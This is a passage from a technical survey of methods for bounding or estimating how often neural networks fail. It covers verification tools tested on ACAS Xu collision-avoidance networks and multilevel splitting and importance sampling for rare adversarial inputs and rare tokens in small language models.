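The experiments used small networks with random weights and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, as well as ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. It scores five possible pieces of advice and recommends the one with the lowest score. Under the tested rule, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, meaning it must not be the least recommended advice.

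| Network | Inputs | Exact share | Time for exact count | Approximate interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 2 | 55.2% | 196 minutes | 54.1% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| Small network | 5 | Not finished | Over 24 hours | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 minutes |
| Small network | 10 | Not finished | Over 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2-7 | 5 | Not finished | Over 24 hours | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 minutes |

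For two inputs, the exact algorithm is slower than trying every point. With inputs rounded to three decimals, the square has about a million points, and a computer can run a network this small on all of them in seconds. Five inputs give about $10^{15}$ points, which is too many to try, and the exact algorithm did not finish either. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) also reports that the exact algorithm did not finish on ACAS Xu within 24 hours, while a statistical estimate took under 16 minutes.

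### The approximate version

The intervals in the table come from CountingProVe, a randomized version of the algorithm. It samples unsafe points in the box and cuts the box at their median along one input, so that about half of the unsafe points fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats the process until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After $s$ cuts, if the unsafe part of the last box fills a share $u$ of the original region, the estimate is

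$$2^{\,s-\beta}\,u,$$

where $\beta$ is a small safety margin.

In the unit square, the median of the unsafe points along $x_1$ is about 0.85. A cut there leaves an unsafe area of 6.25% of the square on each side, so doubling the unsafe area on whichever side the algorithm keeps gives 12.5%. A bad cut at 0.5 would put the whole unsafe triangle on one side, so the doubled figure would be either 0% or 25%, though these would still average 12.5%.

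Each unsafe point survives $s$ random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, so the average of $2^s u$ is the true share. The guarantee depends only on this average. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $c$ times its average with probability at most $1/c$, so the estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. CountingProVe makes $t$ estimates and keeps the smallest, which is too high only if all of them are, so it is a valid lower bound with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$. To get an upper bound, the algorithm does the same for the safe share and subtracts the result from 1.

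Marzari and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, which gives each bound at most a 0.8% chance of being wrong. They describe the interval as correct with at least 99% confidence, but the proof guarantees that figure only for each bound separately, and about 98.4% for both together. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $t = 5$, computing the interval for the two-input network in the table took 32 seconds instead of 34 minutes, but the interval ran from 19% to 84%.

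CountingProVe is also a poor substitute for simple random sampling when the unsafe share is large. For the small networks, it used 1.5 million samples to find the median for each cut. A simple random sample of that size would estimate a share of 55% with a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points, and its guarantee would be probabilistic, like CountingProVe's. Splitting has a clearer advantage over sampling when it gives certain bounds.

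### Splitting with certain bounds

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, replace the exact verifier with a faster method that computes a range for the network's output over a box. If the whole range is safe or the whole range is unsafe, the box needs no more work. Otherwise their tool, PV, splits it, starting with the boxes that have the most probability. At any moment,

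$$\sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(\text{box}) \;\le\; S \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(\text{box}),$$

where $S$ is the unsafe share. The width of the interval is the total probability of the undecided boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its ranges, so the method is not limited to uniform distributions.

The simplest way to get an output range is interval arithmetic, which passes the input ranges through the network. Suppose $x_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.75 and $x_2$ is between 0.75 and 1. Then $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and so is the output. This range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the box stays undecided. The table shows the results of cutting every undecided box in the unit square into four.

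| Side of smallest boxes | Total area proved unsafe | Undecided boxes | Bounds on the unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% to 100% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 1 | 0% to 25% |
| 1/4 | 6.25% | 2 | 6.25% to 18.75% |
| 1/8 | 9.375% | 4 | 9.375% to 15.625% |
| 1/16 | 10.9375% | 8 | 10.9375% to 14.0625% |

After the first round of cuts, each round halves the width and doubles the number of undecided boxes. Some decided boxes touch the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$ at a corner. These corners don't affect the table because a single point has no area.

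Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true share if the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has zero probability. A ReLU network can violate this condition because its output can equal the threshold over a whole area. In the example, the output is 0 on half of the square, so if the threshold were 0 instead of 0.5, a tool with slightly loose output ranges might never classify that half as safe or unsafe. Moving the threshold slightly avoids the problem.

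The proof also requires a splitting rule that eventually cuts every input's range. The rule that worked best in the experiments does not guarantee this, although its bounds are still valid. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side meets this requirement and performs about as well.

The next table gives PV's bounds for three ACAS Xu networks under the same rule and a uniform distribution. PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card. The exact shares come from ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter that ran on more powerful hardware.

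| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share | Time for exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All nine intervals contain the exact share. CountingProVe's intervals for these networks do too, but each took about four hours to compute and was 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points wide. PV's intervals were narrower after one minute.

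### Why more inputs need many more boxes

Cutting the range of each of $d$ inputs into $n$ equal parts produces $n^d$ boxes. The boundary between safe and unsafe inputs has one dimension fewer than the region, so it typically crosses about $n^{d-1}$ boxes, which fill a share of the region roughly proportional to $1/n$. Halving the width of the interval therefore requires doubling $n$, which multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about $2^{d-1}$. This factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 512 for ten. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so cutting every pixel's range in half would produce $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$.

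The number of inputs can affect running time more than the size of the network does. Boetius and colleagues ran PV on networks that predict income from census records. PV solved the problems with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes each, but did not solve the one with eight inputs within an hour. With four inputs, the time hardly changed between networks of 10 and 10,000 neurons. But the larger networks were no better at the task, so their boundaries may not have been more complicated.

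Choosing better cuts reduces the number of boxes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, sample points in an undecided box and keep mostly those whose outputs are close to the threshold. They then fit a regression tree, a sequence of cuts that each divide one input's range. These cuts tend to follow the boundary. The samples only guide the cuts, and a separate program computes output ranges for the resulting boxes, so an unlucky sample can make the interval wider but not wrong.

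The tests used nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs and treated an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" had the lowest score. The new tool's intervals for the probability of an unsafe output were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide and took 47 to 386 seconds to compute. A basic splitting method did not finish within two hours on any of the networks. However, that method always split the longest side, whereas PV normally uses a better rule, so the comparison does not show how much faster the new tool is than PV with its usual rule.

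A nine-input network that lands a simulated rocket was harder to measure. The tool computed each interval in only 13 to 34 seconds, but the intervals were 8 to 65 percentage points wide. The tool stopped once every undecided box had a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so more than 650 boxes must have been left undecided in the 65-point interval.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

A ReLU neuron is linear once the sign of its total is known, so a tool can split on these signs instead of on input ranges. One such split solves the unit-square example. If $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is negative, the output is 0 and safe. Otherwise the output is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the unsafe part is a triangle covering 12.5% of the square.

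This helps when a network has many inputs but the noise is small, because most neurons then keep the same sign throughout the region. However, the pieces are no longer boxes, and the probability of a slanted shape in 784 dimensions is hard to compute.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) estimates these probabilities by random sampling, so its results hold with high confidence (above 99.99% on nearly all problems) rather than certainty. Each test checked whether a prediction stays correct with probability at least 95% under normally distributed noise. The table shows how often PV and the better of BaB-prob's two versions reached an answer within two minutes.

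| Network | Inputs | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

Splitting the input ranges works better for networks with five inputs, while splitting on neurons works better for image networks, though even these are small by current standards. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification tool that also covers video, medical images and graphs. For networks too large for the tool's exact methods, a probabilistic mode runs the network on samples and gives a statistical guarantee.

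### Bounding the whole output distribution

The unsafe share depends on the threshold. The cumulative distribution function covers all thresholds at once, because it gives the probability $F(t)$ that the output is at most $t$. In the unit-square example,

$$F(t) = 1 - \frac{(1-t)^2}{2} \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < 1,$$

and the unsafe share for threshold $t$ is $1 - F(t)$. It is 24.5% for a threshold of 0.3, 12.5% for 0.5 and 2% for 0.8.

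Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, compute guaranteed bounds on the whole function when the inputs are random. They construct ReLU networks whose outputs bound the original network's output from below and above. If $f_{\text{low}} \le f \le f_{\text{high}}$ for every input, then

$$\Pr[f_{\text{high}} \le t] \;\le\; F(t) \;\le\; \Pr[f_{\text{low}} \le t].$$

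For example, if the two bounding networks differ from $f$ by 0.1 in each direction, the unsafe share for a threshold of 0.5 is between 8% and 18%. Reducing the difference to 0.01 narrows the range to between 12.0% and 13.0%. Kofnov and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to the true function as the resolution increases. The method works for convolutional networks and for many activation functions, including smooth ones such as tanh.

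For a classifier, the useful output is the highest score among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's score. The distribution of this difference shows how often the prediction changes and how often it comes close to changing.

### How errors and time limits affect a result

Loose output ranges leave safe boxes undecided. Suppose $x_1$ is between 0 and 1, two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. CROWN, the method in PV and in the tool by Li and colleagues, expresses each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so the two terms cancel.

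Tighter bounds can change the result. Tumlin and colleagues checked whether a digit classifier kept its predictions on 100 images when its weights, not its inputs, changed slightly. For changes of 0.2% in one layer, their method proved 69 predictions safe, while an older method proved 13. Both methods were tested on the same network and images, so at least 56 of the 87 cases the older method left undecided were safe. A low rate of proved cases may therefore be due more to the method than to the network.

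A splitting method has valid bounds at every moment, so when it runs out of time, a table can report those bounds, however wide, instead of leaving the entry blank. Li and colleagues left the basic splitting method's entries blank when it ran out of time in their main comparison, but they reported the bounds in another experiment with a 30-minute limit. For one network in that experiment, the basic method proved that the unsafe share was at most 22.6%, and the new method proved that it was at most 7.1%.

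Floating-point errors are harder to notice because they need not make the interval wider. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so a bound very close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side. Rounding can also make small boxes disappear from the total. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding a box with probability $10^{-9}$ to a total of 0.9 leaves the total unchanged. Boetius and colleagues say that PV does not account for these errors but that an extension could. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, because otherwise the bounds are guaranteed only for ideal arithmetic.

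### What a wide interval can establish

A wide interval can still be enough to decide whether a network is acceptable. If a manufacturer allows an unsafe share of up to 5%, all three networks in PV's table pass after ten seconds. A lower bound above zero proves that unsafe inputs fill at least that much of the region. Two networks can be ranked once their intervals no longer overlap, which is the case for all three after an hour but not after ten seconds.

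The midpoint of an interval can be a poor estimate of the share. For network 4-9, the midpoint after ten seconds is about 1.7%, eleven times the exact share. A network with a lower bound of zero may still be unsafe, because all its unsafe inputs may be in undecided boxes. If a tester suspects that the share is zero, a yes-or-no verifier is often the better tool. One verifier proved in 74 seconds that ACAS Xu network 3-3 never breaks the rule Marzari and colleagues tested, whereas CountingProVe took about four hours and left a share of up to 2.5% possible.

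Valid intervals from different tools can also be combined, as long as they describe the same event and distribution. For ACAS Xu network 2-2, Li and colleagues found an unsafe share between 0.8% and 7.6%, while ProbStar, an older tool, gave 2.0% to 10.7%. If both intervals are valid, the share is between 2.0% and 7.6%.

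## Estimating rare argmax failures by sampling

Exact counts and guaranteed bounds are infeasible to compute for most large networks, so testers draw inputs at random from the distribution $D$ and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but a failure with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a sample of ordinary size.

### Limits of plain sampling

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs and none is adversarial. If the adversarial share is $S$, the chance of this result is $(1-S)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $S$ is 0.299%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.3%. For $n$ draws without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$.

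When there are $k$ failures in $n$ draws, the exact binomial interval (also called the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from $S_L$ to $S_U$, which solve

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}S_L^{\,j}(1-S_L)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}S_U^{\,j}(1-S_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

The lower limit is the share at which the chance of $k$ or more failures is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the share at which the chance of $k$ or fewer is 2.5%. If $k$ is zero, the lower limit is zero. The interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, however small the share is. The more familiar normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, does not guarantee this.

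| Failures in 1,000 draws | Exact 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | −0.04% to 0.64% |
| 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 1.9% to 4.1% |

The exact limit for zero failures is 0.37% here, not 0.30%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

With $n$ draws, the estimate of a small probability $S$ has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{nS}$, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{11}$ draws. With far fewer than $1/S$ draws, the estimate is nearly always zero, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. The same limit applies to text sampled at random from a language model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the expected yield as one hit per $1/\mu$ attempts for an event with probability $\mu$.

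### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of common ones. It dates from work on particle transmission in 1951, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. They use the score $s(x)$, the lead of the strongest rival class over the original one, which is negative while the prediction holds. For rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$, with $L_0 = -\infty$,

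$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big[s(x) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\big].$$

If each factor is 0.1, nine of them make $10^{-9}$. The adaptive version chooses the levels during the run:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from $D$ and compute their scores.
2. Set the level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the others.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
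4. Give each copy many small random changes. Undo any change that takes the input out of the region or puts its score below the level.
5. Return to step 2. Once a tenth or more of the inputs have scores of at least zero, set the level to zero, record the share that reach it and stop.

The estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed levels, times the share recorded at the end. For example, eight completed levels and a final share of 0.37 give $0.1^8 \times 0.37 = 3.7 \times 10^{-9}$.

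Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. A score of zero or more then has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. The first level is about −4.7, the second −3.7 and the third −2.9. The eighth is −0.4, and a tenth of the inputs with scores above it have scores of zero or more.

Step 4 is necessary because copies of the same input add no new information. The random changes follow the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which samples from a distribution by taking a random walk. If $D$ is uniform and the proposed changes are symmetric, the rule in step 4 is enough. For other distributions, the algorithm also rejects some changes that lead to less probable inputs. After enough changes, the copies are close to independent draws from the inputs above the level.

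Under ideal conditions, each factor of 0.1 has a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1 \times 10{,}000) = 0.0009$. Nine factors give a total of 0.0081, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 9%. With 1,000 moves per copy at each of eight intermediate levels, the method runs the network about 80 million times. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision. An event ten times rarer needs only one more level.

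If the event is impossible, the levels approach zero without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero therefore doesn't prove that the event is impossible, but a positive estimate always comes with actual adversarial inputs, which prove that it can happen.

### Splitting on image classifiers

Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 rules could be broken. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about three seconds per rule. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per rule and missed eight of the 172. Both methods correctly estimated a violation probability of zero for the other 328.

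They then used it on image classifiers, letting every pixel vary within a fixed limit. The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, was a DenseNet with about two million parameters. The estimates closely matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure. For smaller perturbations, plain sampling found too few failures to check the estimates. The evidence for them there is that they continued a smooth curve and stabilized as the number of moves increased.

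One DenseNet estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while 5 million plain draws took about an hour. At the latter speed, the $10^{11}$ draws needed to estimate a probability of $10^{-9}$ would take more than two years.

The method is unbiased if step 4 produces perfect samples and the scores vary continuously, but a finite number of moves gives only approximate samples. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as MNIST digits and needed more moves for similar accuracy. Keeping half of the inputs at each level instead of a tenth increased the bias for rarer events. Repeated runs gave similar estimates in these tests, but similar estimates can share the same bias, so a better check is to increase the number of moves and see whether the estimate changes.

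Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier during training that protects against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 test images, the typical adversarial share fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it started to rise again after about 20 passes through the data.

### Rare tokens in language models

A tester can nudge a pixel slightly, but replacing one word with another is always a jump. This makes the random walk harder to apply to text. Wu and Hilton set out the problem for language models in 2024. They choose a target token $t$, draw a prompt $x$ from a distribution $D$ and ask how often greedy decoding would produce $t$ as the next token:

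$$S_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\big].$$

This is the adversarial share with $t$ as the only adversarial output.

They tested three transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. Each had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represented each position in the text with 512 numbers. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words. The random tokens within each prompt were independent, so the "English" prompts were jumbles of words instead of sentences.

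Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They picked up to 256 target tokens per case with measured probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could use about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model per target. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 0.7% chance of producing a target of probability $10^{-7}$ even once.

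### Searching for prompts

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution $Q$, under which the target is more common, and corrects for the change. If $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of prompt $x$ under the two distributions, then

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k z_k(x) = t\big]\right].$$

For example, suppose a model outputs the target only when the last two words are both "blue", and each word is independently "blue" with probability 0.001. The true probability is one in a million. If $Q$ raises each chance to 0.5, a quarter of the prompts produce the target. Each of these gets a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or 4 in a million, so the average over all prompts is again one in a million.

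Wu and Hilton built two samplers of this kind. Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. It uses the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much each possible token would raise that logit, and makes the tokens that would raise it more likely. It then repeats the estimate with prompts from the new distribution. ITGIS assumes that tokens contribute to the logit roughly additively. If the logit is high only when two tokens match, ITGIS may miss the pattern, because neither token raises the logit by itself.

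Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt:

$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/\tau},$$

where a smaller constant $\tau$ concentrates the samples more strongly on prompts with a high target logit. A random walk replaces one token at a time and uses gradients to choose promising replacements. MHIS can therefore find combinations of tokens, but it relies on the walk reaching all the important groups of prompts within the budget.

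Both methods have to find a prompt that produces the target, which can be much harder than estimating the probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can immediately estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

### Recombining activations

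Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) avoids the search by working inside the network, with the vector of 512 activations from which the last layer computes the logits. QLD collects these vectors for 65,536 ordinary prompts and transforms them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In these coordinates, it finds the shortest vector that would make the target the top token, then splits every activation vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.

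QLD then combines the $a$ from each prompt with the $b$ from every prompt. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion here. The estimate is the share of artificial activations that make the target the top token. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that make the target the top token form a single interval, so a program can sort the $a$ values and count those in the interval without checking every pair.

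The main assumption is that $a$ and $b$ are independent. Rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is weaker. Suppose $a$ is a standard normal variable and $b$ equals $a$ or $-a$ with equal probability. They are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value. The true probability that $a + b$ exceeds 6 is about 1 in 1,500, but treating them as independent gives about 1 in 90,000. The estimate can also be too high, if large values of $a$ and $b$ occur together in the artificial pairs but never in reality.

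QLD also needs both parts to contribute. If the target appears whenever $a$ alone is above some value, the pairs add nothing and QLD needs about $1/S_t$ samples, as plain sampling does. If two independent normal parts contribute equally, it needs only about $1/\sqrt{S_t}$. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than the budget allowed, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched the importance samplers'. The effect of unequal contributions would shrink with more samples, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

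Gaussian logit difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then extrapolates to a gap of zero.

### The 2024 results

An error of $10^{-8}$ is trivial for a probability of $10^{-5}$ and enormous for one of $10^{-9}$. Wu and Hilton therefore scored each estimate $\hat S$ by its ratio to the true probability $S$, with a formula based on the Itakura–Saito divergence:

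$$\frac{S}{\hat S} - \ln\frac{S}{\hat S} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first transformed every estimate $v$ to $a v^c + b$, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ chosen to minimize the loss for each method, model and distribution. The table shows the average loss after this adjustment.

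| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess replaces plain sampling, which would estimate zero for nearly every target. Importance sampling did best, but its errors were still large. A method would get the same loss, 1.48, if every estimate were 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

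The ranking also depended on the prompts. In the four-layer model, MHIS did better than ITGIS on prompts that listed words for letters of the alphabet (0.55 versus 2.30, where lower is better), but ITGIS did better on Spanish words. The importance samplers must be rerun for each target, whereas QLD can reuse one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets. A tester who wants to check many tokens might therefore choose QLD even though it is less accurate.

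### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same models and prompts. Its method, GA-AMLS, changes activations instead of text because activations can change by small amounts. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the levels rise until the score reaches zero.

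To model which activations are plausible for the random walk, GA-AMLS rescales activations from 65,536 ordinary prompts, as QLD does, and fits a distribution to them. It models each coordinate with a Student t distribution, which resembles a normal curve but gives extreme values more probability. The walk uses the slope of the fitted distribution to propose moves towards typical activations, and rejects any move that falls below the current level.

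GA-AMLS therefore estimates the probability of the target under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real prompts. It also treats the coordinates as independent, so, as with QLD, an activation with a high score may not correspond to any possible text. This means that a positive estimate, unlike one from a search for prompts, does not prove that some prompt produces the target.

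### A loss that stays finite at zero

Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss, because the 2024 adjustment needs the true probabilities that a tester is trying to find. Their shifted-power Bregman loss for an estimate $\hat S$ is

$$S^{\alpha-2}\int_{S}^{\hat S} \frac{t-S}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when $\hat S$ is zero. The factor in front makes the loss from a tenfold error about the same for common and rare events. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss is about 59 whether an estimate is a thousand times too high or a thousand times too low. At $\alpha = 2$, which gives the Itakura–Saito loss when $\varepsilon$ is zero, the loss is about 6 for the overestimate and 992 for the underestimate.

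| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$ (1, 2 and 4 layers) | $\alpha = 2$ (1, 2 and 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

With balanced penalties, GA-AMLS has the lowest average loss, although its lead in the two-layer model is small. When underestimates carry a larger penalty, QLD has the lowest loss in all three models. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it incurs the larger penalty less often.

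The importance samplers fell from first place in 2024 to last, mainly because they often returned zero. The 2024 adjustment turned each zero into a reasonable positive number. Here, a zero for a true probability of $10^{-7}$ incurs a penalty of about 330 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and about 300,000 at $\alpha = 2$. These penalties depend on $\varepsilon$, so the size of the gap depends partly on the value chosen. When Parulekar and Liu varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD hardly changed. They also fixed a bug in QLD's published code, which improved its results.

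The errors are still large compared with those of a constant guess. Answering $10^{-7}$ for every token in this range would be wrong by a factor of at most 100, giving a loss of at most about 16 at $\alpha = 1.5$, which is lower than every average in the table. At $\alpha = 2$, always answering $10^{-5}$ would give a loss of at most 8.2 per token. These guesses rely on the known range of the test tokens and don't distinguish more likely tokens from less likely ones, so they would be useless in practice. A few very bad estimates can also dominate an average, and GA-AMLS may be much better than a constant on most tokens. Its loss on the hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model was 273 at $\alpha = 1.5$. Without those prompts, its average for that model would be 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

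The true probabilities are also uncertain, because they are estimated from counts over $2^{32}$ prompts. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ is expected to appear only about four times, and the exact binomial interval for four appearances runs from about $0.25 \times 10^{-9}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-9}$. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, or fewer than 50, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model at $\alpha = 1.5$. It kept its lead when they gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

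### Estimating from the weights alone

Another approach calculates the probability from the network's weights, without running any inputs through it. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ for a standard normal input $x$. The output is positive with probability $\Phi(-10)$, or about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, which is too small for sampling to distinguish this neuron from one that always outputs zero.

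For a whole network, the calculation goes layer by layer. If the values in one layer have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, multiplying them by a weight matrix $W$ gives exactly mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. The activation function is where the approximation enters. Wu describes covariance propagation, which treats the values as jointly normal, computes their mean and covariance after the ReLU, and passes only these to the next layer.

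*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this by also tracking higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 and 2025 work.) The networks are fully connected, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total is close to normal and a few cumulants describe it well. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, provided the required error is small enough.

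To test the method on rare events, they used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and estimated the probability that a neuron's total in the last hidden layer is above 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 plain samples, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about 2 in a million. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that. With the same amount of computation, the method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were close to 2 in 100 million.

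These results do not yet extend to trained networks. Training creates relationships between weights that the method does not account for, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a successful version may need information about how training produced them. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version they tested did worse than sampling. They measured computation in arithmetic operations, but minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

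### When an estimate can mislead

Finding no failures with importance sampling is much weaker evidence that they are rare than finding none with plain sampling. After 65,536 plain draws without a hit, the tester can put a 95% upper limit of about 5 in 100,000 on the probability. The same number of draws from $Q$ gives no such limit, because $Q$ may almost never produce the prompts that lead to the target. A positive estimate can be too low for the same reason. If one group of prompts contributes $10^{-7}$ to the target's probability and another contributes $10^{-6}$, a sampler that finds only the first group will give a stable estimate that is 11 times too low.

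Agreement between repeated runs is also a poor test of the activation methods' accuracy. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, and the differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. Almost all the error was therefore a consistent bias for each token, which averaging more runs would not remove.

Much of this bias in GA-AMLS seems to come from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu varied how much probability it gave to extreme activations, using 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The figure was 8% with the standard Student t setting and zero with an even heavier tail. It was also zero with a version in which coordinates can be extreme together, but with 12 targets, a drop from 8% to zero is a change in a single token.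 The random walk itself appeared to work, since it took 900 steps at each level and its scores became nearly independent within tens of steps.

Calibration against true probabilities can hide all of these problems. When scoring a token, Wu and Hilton fitted their adjustment without it, so the fit could not depend on that token's true probability. The fit still used the true probabilities of the other tokens in the same test, which a tester in practice would not have. A fairer approach is to choose settings using events that plain sampling can measure. Both studies did this for some settings, using tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. The tester must then assume that these settings also work for much rarer events.

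### From small transformers to large ones

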